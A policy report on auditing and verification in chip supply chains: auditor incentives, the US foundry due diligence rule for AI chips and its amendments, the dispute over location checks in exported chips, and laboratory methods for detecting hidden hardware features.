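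*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. About half of the 473 plants carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

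Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited went on to cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the payment rule. But it shows that the usual arrangement can produce nearly worthless reports, and that a regulator can fix much of the problem without replacing private auditors.

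The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) already does some of what worked in Gujarat. It selects the audit firm, which removes the factory's most direct way to reward leniency. Under its *Scheme* document, the RBA can send someone to shadow an auditor at any time and can suspend auditors for bribery or dishonest scores. According to the *RBA 2021 Annual Report*, a senior manager receives a notice to review any audit that scores well above the regional average, and the RBA ranks audit firms by quality.

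The system still has weak points. The alliance considers cost when it chooses a firm, which may favour quick audits. It normally sends the same firm back to check priority findings. The firm may send the same auditor, and Short and colleagues found that returning auditors reported fewer violations. Shadowing is also a weaker test than a repeat measurement, because auditors are likely to be more careful when observed. The rules also allow customers and factories to manage audits themselves, using approved auditors. The alliance does not accept these audits for its silver, gold and platinum awards, which suggests that it trusts them less.

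The alliance's figures on appeals are weak evidence of whether auditors are lenient. It received 57 appeals in 2024, and 83% of the cases ended in agreement with the auditor. But factories file these appeals to contest findings against them, and they have no reason to complain about violations the auditor missed.

In a small trial in 2024, the Responsible Business Alliance paid for ten audits covering only chemical safety, at sites in Mexico, China, Taiwan, Thailand and the Philippines. These audits were better than the general audit at finding violations on the 16 criteria they shared. The alliance does not say how much better, and ten sites is a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that general auditors miss things because they lack time or expertise, and changing who pays them would not fix that. A fab uses far more hazardous chemicals than a plant that assembles laptops, so I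 expect the gap to matter more in fabs.

The alliance describes an audit as a snapshot and "not a guarantee that a site is without issues". In 2024, employers repaid workers $47 million in recruitment fees after the alliance raised the matter with members and suppliers. People at member factories worked an average of five hours a week less than those at non-member factories, although this may be because companies with shorter hours are more willing to join.

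Under the Common Criteria, the company both chooses and pays the laboratory, which in theory gives the laboratory a stronger incentive to be lenient. The main safeguard is the certification body, which reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate and does not depend on the company for repeat business in the way the laboratory does. A laboratory that passes bad sites also risks losing its licence.

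### Accredited auditors for AI chip exports

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but the agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has few inspectors relative to the number of chips in circulation. In March 2026, Aarne and Grunewald proposed a system of accredited private auditors in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. A later paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), describes tasks that such auditors could perform. BIS had not created an accreditation system when the later paper appeared.

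As in the RBA's system, a central body would approve private firms, and those firms would carry out the visits. But the central body would be a government agency and the standard would be export law, so a bad finding could lead to an investigation and penalties instead of a correction plan.

Auditors could trace chips through the supply chain, much as timber and palm oil are traced. They would pick a random sample and follow each chip through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, from the manufacturer to the building where it is supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge papers and many chips pass through small resellers in several countries. They rate visits to data centres as high. There the auditor would compare serial numbers on a sample of chips with those reported to BIS, and test whether the equipment works,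 since a company can show inspectors substitutes. Auditors could also review whether an exporter had properly checked who its customers were, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as medium.

The paper leaves many of the checks to BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor. If exporters could pick their own auditors, those auditors would face the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat, with much more money at stake. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning the auditors itself, collecting the fees centrally and repeating some of the inspections.

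Auditors would also need a reliable list of chips to check against. American rules do not generally require data centres to keep inventory logs of their chips, and BIS's export records show what companies have shipped, not what is in a building today. One class of approved data centres must already keep such logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending this rule to others. For a chain of custody that starts at the factory, the list would have to begin with the serial numbers recorded at final test.

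## The American due diligence rule for foundries

Private export auditors would trace AI chips after they leave the factory. Since January 2025, an American rule has required foundries and packaging companies to establish what kind of chip they are making, and for whom, before they ship it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rule after dies made by TSMC turned up in Huawei's AI processors. The rule applies to plants in Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States.

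### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

Huawei has been under a strict American export ban since 2020. In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights took apart two of its AI accelerators, the Ascend 910B and 910C, and found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside them. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered the dies as if they were its own products and diverted them to Huawei. In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) values the wafers at roughly $500 million and writes that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis.

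The two figures are consistent. If a wafer cost $10,000 and gave 60 working dies, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or three million dies. At two dies per processor, that is enough for 1.5 million processors, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025.

TSMC must have known how many wafers it had sold to Sophgo. But it had a false account of what the dies were and who would use them, so a perfect count of its output would not have exposed the scheme. A company with no access to the factory made the discovery, after Huawei had the dies.

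The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced the new rule and Sophgo's addition to the Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers need a special licence to deal with. TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. TSMC's own case was still unresolved in August 2026, when the committee's chairman described a $1 billion penalty as "potential". That would be twice the value of the wafers, and American export law generally caps civil fines at twice the transaction's value.

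### What a foundry could check before 2025

Whether an AI chip needs an export licence depends mainly on how fast it calculates, and the foundry usually got that figure from its customer. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the think tank CSIS, describes how hard it was for foundries to detect false performance claims.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required foundries to investigate before shipping if they saw that a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS (2025) later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit, and this warning sign did not cover them. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful. A foundry that shipped bare dies would not see the memory packaged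 with them.

### The presumption and three ways to overcome it

Under the 2025 rule, a foundry now has to presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres if it is made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, or if it has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Most of these chips go into phones, computers and other ordinary products. Unless the foundry can overcome the presumption, it has to follow the licensing rules for AI accelerators. Packaging companies have to make the same presumption, but their customers don't.

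One way to overcome it is for the chip to come from an approved designer. BIS began with a list of 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A committee of American government departments decides who joins, after looking at a company's ownership, its record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion. The committee can also require a site visit. Companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent can't join, because BIS expects them to face pressure to give foundries false information.

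The rule also created a temporary class of authorized designers for companies that BIS had not vetted individually. They had to be based in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, made up largely of American allies and members of export control agreements. They could not have a parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. They also had to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. For both classes, the foundry can rely on the designer's statement of how the chip performs.

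The other two ways depend on a transistor count. A foundry can package the chip itself, anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit. An approved OSAT, a packaging company on a second BIS list, can also make this attestation. That list started with 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

The ceiling depends on the year of shipment and on whether the package contains HBM:

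| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion transistors | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no separate figure |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule omits 2028. Taken literally, this omission would return the ceiling to 30 billion transistors that year, but it is probably a drafting mistake. The increases presumably allow for ordinary processors, which gain transistors with each generation. The ceiling does not rise for chips with HBM because they are much more likely to be AI accelerators.

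Nobody literally counts transistors. The foundry or OSAT uses an estimate:

estimated count of a die = transistor density of the process × area of the die

It then adds up the transistor counts of the dies in the package. The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, even if the designer used fewer. The ceiling therefore limits, in effect, the area of silicon. On a process with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up 300 square millimetres. If the density doubles, the limit falls to 150 square millimetres.

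### One order under the 2025 rule

Suppose a small company in Singapore designs a chip for security cameras and orders it from TSMC in 2025. The process fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, and the die measures 120 square millimetres, so the chip has an estimated 12 billion transistors.

The process is newer than 16 nanometres, so TSMC has to presume that this is an AI chip. The customer is not an approved designer, and companies from Singapore cannot be authorized designers. TSMC therefore needs a transistor count. If it packages the chip in Taiwan, it can attest that the package holds 12 billion transistors and ship it without a licence. If the customer prefers to have ASE package the chip, ASE has to make the attestation.

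If the customer wants the wafers sent to a cheaper packaging company that is not on the list, TSMC has no attestation it can use and has to apply for a licence, even though the chip is the same. It would also need a licence if the customer planned to put four of the dies in one package, because the package would contain 48 billion transistors in total.

Suppose the customer is a front for Huawei and the die is an accelerator of 600 square millimetres. The estimate is 60 billion transistors, twice the ceiling, not counting memory or a second die. The customer can still claim that the chip is slow or meant for cameras, but that no longer affects the result. Sophgo's order would probably have failed this test if TSMC or the packaging company had reported the area honestly.

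BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year. Designers in Taiwan and the allied countries provide the great majority of foundries' revenue, and they could still have chips made without a licence.

### Why the rule relies on process and transistor count

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the two measures because the companies handling the chip can verify them. A foundry knows which process it is running and the area of each die, and the packaging company knows how many dies go into the package, so together they can work out the transistor count. Performance is much harder to check because, according to BIS, contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file it can be hard to tell how fast the finished chip will be.

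Transistor count is a crude measure of AI performance, since a large processor for a laptop or network switch could exceed 30 billion transistors without being much use for training AI. The approved list deals with many of these cases. Apple and Cisco are both on it, so the transistor count does not matter for their chips. The rule mainly burdens smaller companies and any designer that BIS does not trust.

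The count is also only as reliable as the company that reports it. Foundries and OSATs earn money from the orders they are checking, so their checks are not independent. Fear of a large fine is their main incentive to report accurately, so the outcome of the TSMC case matters somewhat beyond TSMC. In its rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) goes further and requires an independent third party in the United States to test the chips' performance. That works for a finished accelerator, but a foundry shipping bare dies has no complete product to test.

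### What foundries report to BIS

Foundries must report every quarter on the AI chips they make for authorized designers, including chips they only presume to be AI chips. Each report lists the designer's name, address and contact person, the products, and the quantity sold. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due by the end of May.

Each report also includes a vetting form. The foundry checks whether the designer is a genuine business and whether anyone involved is on an American sanctions or export control list. It also looks for signs of diversion, such as a shipping agent named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If the foundry cannot resolve a worrying answer, it must investigate further before going ahead.

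An outsider would need quantities by product and customer to monitor AI chip production, but these reports leave out most of the important chips. They do not cover approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the companies that take most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. BIS set up the reports to watch less familiar customers, and it would have to extend them to approved designers to approximate a production count. This would not require new inspectors, because the foundries already hold the figures.

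### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, accepted the need for export controls but asked BIS to change several details. Some of these changes would weaken the rule very little.

Foundries make test chips to check their own processes, and sometimes send them to an OSAT to be packaged and returned. The association asked for an exemption for these chips. This seems safe as long as the foundry can show that the chips came back.

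Multi-project wafers are a similar case. Several customers share a wafer to try out their designs, and each receives perhaps a few hundred dies. The association wanted an exemption, if necessary with a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer for each production run. Six hundred dies are very few compared with the millions that went to Huawei. However, a yearly limit would be safer, because a customer could get around a limit on each run by ordering repeatedly.

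The timing of the attestation is also a problem. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafers. The package does not exist yet, so the OSAT can only attest to a plan. The association asked BIS to let foundries ship to approved OSATs without the attestation. This would lose little, because the OSAT must still overcome the presumption itself before it sends the finished chip on, and a transistor count at that stage would be better evidence.

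The request to exempt every chip with fewer than ten billion transistors is riskier. Four dies with nine billion each would make a package of 36 billion, which is the kind of evasion BIS was worried about. The association offered a narrower exemption that would not cover dies with HBM or fast connections to other dies. That would block this form of evasion, but the foundry might have to study the design to find the connections, and its contract may not allow that.

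The association also wanted BIS to leave out "dummy" transistors, which only help the factory produce an even surface. This objection has little force, because the estimate uses the density of the process and the area of the die, so adding dummies to a die of the same size doesn't raise the estimate. Subtracting them would require examining the layout, and the foundry could no longer calculate the number without the customer's help.

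The association also argued that an approved company's subsidiaries should be approved too. Failing that, it wanted a parent company's attestation to count for a packaging plant in an embargoed country. The first request is reasonable for plants in most places. The second would let a head office vouch for work in China that it may not have seen, even though BIS excluded companies based there because they could be pressured to misreport.

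### How the rule reaches Taiwan and South Korea

The United States claims authority over many chips that never enter its territory. Under its foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip can fall under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The same applies if the plant that made it, or a major part of that plant, is such a product. BIS holds that no one can make advanced chips without American technology, software and tools. On that basis, American rules apply to a wafer that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sends to a packaging company in Malaysia.

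BIS can enforce the rule because foundries depend on American suppliers and customers. It can fine a foreign company or put it on the Entity List. In November 2026, it also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to tighten controls on the AI chips they can buy. American officials can do all this without a right to enter a Taiwanese fab, but without that right they rely heavily on what the foundry tells them. The method also depends on the American share of the supply chain, and SMIC, which works for Huawei, has little reason to report transistor counts to BIS honestly.

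Taiwan and South Korea also have export controls. Taiwan requires permits for strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations that its exporters can't supply without a permit. South Korea licenses exports of strategic goods and separately restricts the transfer of technologies it considers vital to the country, including some chipmaking technologies. Neither appears to have an equivalent of the American presumption or transistor count.

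Taiwan and South Korea have little say over a standard their companies have to follow. The industry association wanted the United States to align its controls with those of the other main supplier countries, partly for fear that buyers would switch to chips outside American control. The United States works with allies on supply chains through a pact called Pax Silica, but the foundry rule did not come from an international agreement, and BIS can change it alone.

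### Doubts, a postponed deadline and a stricter rule

BIS has changed the rule twice in 2026, after a year of uncertainty about whether part of it still applied. The uncertainty began in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which dated from the same week of January 2025 as the foundry rule. The AI Diffusion Rule had introduced the worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, on which the foundry rule relied. A foundry could therefore argue that it no longer needed a licence to send dies to an unknown designer outside China. The House Select Committee on China asked BIS to settle the question in August 2026. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout.

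From 13 April 2026, authorized designers would have needed to apply for approved status to stay authorized. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's guide, applicants would remain authorized for only 180 days after applying.

Six days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. The agency expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A company that applies on the last day would keep its status until 29 June 2027. If the agency has not decided by then, the company's chips would have to pass the transistor-count test or get a licence. The postponement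 suggests that vetting designers one by one is slow, even when most of them come from friendly countries.

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were a more urgent concern in Washington. The Taipei Times article *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported in June that a Republican and a Democratic senator had asked the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for these subsidiaries. Days earlier, BIS had moved to close a similar loophole for finished chips such as Nvidia's.

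The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the rule for foundries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, a transistor count by a foundry or approved OSAT is no longer enough if the chip's designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, Russia or another country of concern. The same now applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. 이 says the aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts that each stay below the transistor ceiling.

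The Singapore company's camera chip therefore no longer qualifies by having only 12 billion transistors. The company must become an approved designer, or TSMC must get a licence. BIS has replaced a measure that foundries could check with its own judgement of the customer. That makes sense if Chinese companies were splitting designs, since a foundry could count each chip's transistors accurately and still not know what the order was for. But the change also covers chips that are far too small to matter for AI. BIS will have to vet more companies, although it has just postponed a deadline for lack of time.

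The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide. American law therefore still covers these chips everywhere, but whether they need a licence now seems to depend much more on the destination and the customer's parent company. A front company in a country outside the listed groups might be able to exploit this. BIS also requires foreign foundries to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, so the controls depend heavily on how well foundries can trace the owners.

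The effects on ordinary chips appeared within days. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a reported halt in shipments of 16- and 14-nanometre chips for phones, televisions and cars. Korean companies may also lose business, because six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, including Samsung. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

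## Checking finished chips for hidden features

Governments disagree about what should be inside AI chips. Nvidia had slowed down its H20 chip to meet American export limits so that it could sell the chip in China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to ask whether the H20 had a back door, a hidden way for someone else to reach or control the chip. One reason the regulator gave was that American lawmakers wanted to require location checks in exported chips.

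### The dispute over location checks

U.S. lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, mainly out of concern about smuggling. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require companies such as Nvidia to equip chips with location-verification technology before exporting them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

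The sponsors also argue that the technology exists. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. This is a weak precedent, because Google owns both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to evade its own tracking. On 23 July 2025, eight days before the Chinese summons, the White House published an AI action plan that called on agencies to explore location checks to keep chips out of "countries of concern" (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement*).

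The Chinese regulator treated the same proposals as grounds for suspicion. It also cited American AI experts who had said that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was ready. Its announcement offered no technical evidence that the H20 had a back door, but the worry is reasonable. A chip that proves its location has to exchange signals with a server that American officials trust, and a Chinese buyer would find it hard to tell whether that server could also switch the chip off.

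The bill is meant to address part of this concern. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft prohibits features that weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable it without due process. It leaves more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a feasibility study. This may satisfy an American cloud company, but it is less likely to reassure a buyer in Beijing, because the due process would be American and the more intrusive measures are only postponed.

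Nvidia denied the accusation and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. In December 2025, when it announced monitoring software for data centres, it wrote that its processors "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia has an interest in reassuring both governments. It would lose Chinese customers if they believed the regulator, and it could lose export licences if the US government thought it was helping smugglers.

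Nvidia seems to have been more positive about tracking in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats a statement by Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

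Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that this is impossible without deploying it first. According to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have at least demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Another objection is that buyers in friendly countries might also prefer chips that do not report to American servers.

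The bill is close to becoming law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included it and two other export control measures in the final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on course to pass the package within days. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to stop sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, though less capable chips could presumably still be sold there.

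A location check on a chip sold legally to a Chinese customer would do little to prevent smuggling into China, because the chip is already there. The US government could exempt such chips without losing much. But an exemption alone would not settle the dispute, because the customer would still need a way to verify that the exempt chips lacked the location-checking mechanism.

### What a location check involves

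Under the Chip Security Act as drafted, a company could rely on inspections of the buildings where its chips are, written statements, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America. The choice matters to a buyer who suspects hidden features, because inspections require no change to the chip.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of check: visits, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only visits and one form of geolocation, ping-based verification, met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommends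 visits to follow up suspicious results.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond means that the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than light. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia, and it could not identify a building.

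Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, is a program that customers install on their servers. It reports on the condition of the chips and can verify their identity and location. The program was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, without saying when this would start. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone.

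Some buyers will accept tracking if it gets them chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, who would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped his customers get approval. He also complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement.

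Chinese buyers can more easily accept tracking software that they install themselves, such as Fleet Intelligence, than a tracking circuit in the chip, because parts of the software are open source and they can read them. American officials prefer the circuit, because a smuggler can decline to install software. The same location check can therefore be good practice under one country's rules and a security threat under another's. An international standard would have to list openly the tracking functions a chip may contain, and inspectors would have to check that the chip contained those and no others.

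### Taking a chip apart

The most thorough way to check what a chip contains destroys the chip. An inspector chooses a few chips at random from a shipment or warehouse and keeps them sealed until the laboratory opens them. If the seller picked the samples, the test would show only that the seller had some good chips.

The laboratory then removes the package and reaches the circuit from the back. A finished die has its transistors at the bottom and many layers of wiring on top. Underneath the transistors is plain silicon, typically hundreds of micrometres thick, whereas the working layers are measured in nanometres. Removing this silicon from the back is therefore quicker than stripping off the wiring one layer at a time. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues ground away most of the silicon with a computer-controlled milling machine and dissolved the rest with an etching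 chemical.

A scanning electron microscope then takes several thousand pictures of the exposed layer. Software stitches them together, flips the image (because the chip is imaged from behind) and corrects the slight distortion that stitching introduces. The software can then lay the image over the design file.

Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as NAND or NOR gates. They fill the gaps between them with filler cells, which do no computing. Puschner and colleagues used software to check both kinds of cell against the design file. Where the file lists filler, the software looked for vias, the vertical connections between layers that a working cell needs. Vias there mean that someone has added logic. The software also compared each working cell with a reference picture of its type, so it would detect a NOR gate where the file lists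 a NAND.

A laboratory can also reconstruct the whole circuit from a chip and compare it with the original design. According to *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022), this is very expensive, uses up many chips and can take months. Comparing pictures of the chip with the design file is much faster because the file already specifies what should be in each position.

### Why the inspector needs a reference design

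Without the design file, the inspector has a detailed picture of the chip but cannot tell which cells should be there. The inspector could instead compare the chip with another that everyone trusts. If the two match, they have the same layout, including any back door in the trusted chip.

Comparing images of a chip with its design file tests whether the factory followed the design, but not whether the design itself is sound. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) separates these two kinds of trust. Puschner and colleagues assume that the design can be trusted and that the factory may not be, which would suit Nvidia if it wanted to know whether TSMC had made the chip it ordered. But in the H20 dispute, the Chinese regulator suspects the designer. If Nvidia had put a back door in the design, it would be in the file too, so the comparison would not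 reveal it.

To settle China's question about hidden features, someone would have to study the chip's design and work out what each block does. The design file shows the position of every cell and wire, so a competitor such as Huawei could use it to learn how Nvidia arranges its circuits, and an attacker could use it to look for weaknesses. American export law would probably also forbid Nvidia from giving the file to Chinese inspectors.

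A comparison can work with less than the complete design file. Puschner and colleagues published reduced versions of their files, and their demonstration program loads one that contains only the standard cells and the lowest metal layer. A reduced file shows an inspector where the cells are without revealing all the wiring. This would help a buyer who trusts the designer and wants to check the factory. It would be much less useful for judging the design itself, because a circuit's function depends on how its cells are connected.

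The two sides could also agree on a laboratory that would hold the design, review it in confidence and report only whether it found undeclared functions. Licensed laboratories already evaluate passport chips under similar secrecy. Washington and Beijing would struggle to find a laboratory they both trusted, and it would be an obvious target for spies.

Bellemare proposes publishing the design. Anyone could then look for back doors in it, and imaging would show whether the factory had followed it. He has in mind security chips for blockchain systems, whose users already value openness. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of a leading AI accelerator, because the design is much of what it sells. The company could perhaps publish the part that handles security and location, but buyers would still have to trust it about the rest of the chip.

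Al Hasan and colleagues address the smaller problem of getting reliable reference pictures of the cells. They propose using spare space on the chip for a test circuit that contains every type of standard cell. Engineers would test this circuit electrically and photograph it, then compare the other cells on the same chip with those pictures. This would account for small differences between factories and production runs. But the method needs the designer's cooperation before manufacture, so it can't help with chips that already exist.

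### How well imaging has worked

Puschner and colleagues' study, presented in 2023, is a rare public test of the whole procedure. It used four genuine chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctorate, each from a different generation of manufacturing. Since the researchers could not alter finished chips, Moos simulated factory tampering by altering the design files, so that each chip differed from its file in ten places. His colleagues then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

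| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where cells of different types look more alike. The software also raised 517 false alarms in total. On the 28-nanometre chip, someone could check the 367 flagged cells by eye and find seven real changes, though the work would be tedious.

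The 90-nanometre chip had far more false alarms than the two chips with the next-smallest features, which suggests that image quality matters as well as cell size. Debris or dust affected 161 cells, which would account for nearly a third of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that one hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expect better results from a clean room, a microscope built for photographing chips, and machine learning.

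Six replaced cells are too few to give a reliable miss rate. Missing half of them may also matter less than it seems, because a hidden function would probably need many cells and an inspector only has to find one. If ten cells were altered and each had an independent 50% chance of being detected, an inspector would miss all ten about once in a thousand tests. The real chance of missing them all would be higher, because a poor image tends to spoil neighbouring cells together.

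The larger doubt is whether the method would work on an AI accelerator. TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres in 2011, and the newest chips belong to the 2-nanometre generation. These names no longer give the size of any particular feature, but a current accelerator packs roughly ten times as many transistors into each square millimetre as a 28-nanometre chip. It is also much larger. The 28-nanometre sample covered 0.96 square millimetres, while the largest dies that a lithography machine can print in one piece cover about 800.

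At the speed the team achieved at 28 nanometres, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph such a die. If false alarms were as frequent per square millimetre, the software would raise about 300,000 of them. Both figures are probably too low, because smaller cells need sharper images and there are more of them for the software to confuse. The figures also cover only one die, and Nvidia's B300 has two large logic dies.

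Faster equipment would help a great deal. Al Hasan and colleagues set out to scan a 16-square-millimetre chip, made at 22 nanometres, in less than a day. That would be about 25 times faster than Puschner and colleagues managed at 28 nanometres. At that speed, an 800-square-millimetre die would take 50 days. They planned to save time by scanning the whole area quickly and then taking close-ups of the parts that matter. Inspectors could also divide the work among several microscopes, and they could scan only the parts of the chip that handle security and communication. Scanning only those parts again depends on the designer telling inspectors truthfully where they are.

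### X-rays, power and ordinary tests

X-rays can show the inside of a chip without destroying it. An ordinary X-ray of an AI chip should show how many dies and memory stacks the package contains, and might expose an extra component. Seeing individual transistors is far harder. In 2024, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged a processor of the 7-nanometre generation at a resolution of about 4 nanometres, which is fine enough to show transistors. But the researchers used a particle accelerator as their X-ray source and imaged a tiny piece cut from the chip. They have not shown that this method could scan a whole AI chip.

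Electrical measurements are much quicker. A chip's power use varies slightly with what it is doing, so extra circuits or altered software can change the pattern. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) recorded the power use of microcontrollers, the simple processors found in appliances and machinery, as the devices ran a standard task. They trained a neural network only on recordings from untampered devices, and it could then flag a device whose power use departed from the normal pattern.

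Thummala and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept and as a middle level of screening. A company could measure every device and send the unusual ones to a laboratory for detailed imaging, which takes days to weeks per device. The method has to learn from trusted examples, so a feature present in every chip would look normal. An AI accelerator is also far more complex than a microcontroller, and a small extra circuit would change its total power use by a tiny fraction. Power use already varies between chips of the same design because of small manufacturing differences, and it changes as chips age.

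| Method | What the inspector compares the chip with | Does the chip survive? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Design file | No | Finding added or replaced cells in a few samples |
| X-ray imaging | Design file or images of a trusted chip | Yes for the package, usually not for fine detail | Checking which components a package contains |
| Power and electrical measurements | Measurements of trusted chips | Yes | Screening many chips for unusual ones |
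| Ordinary functional tests | Specification | Yes | Showing that the declared functions work |

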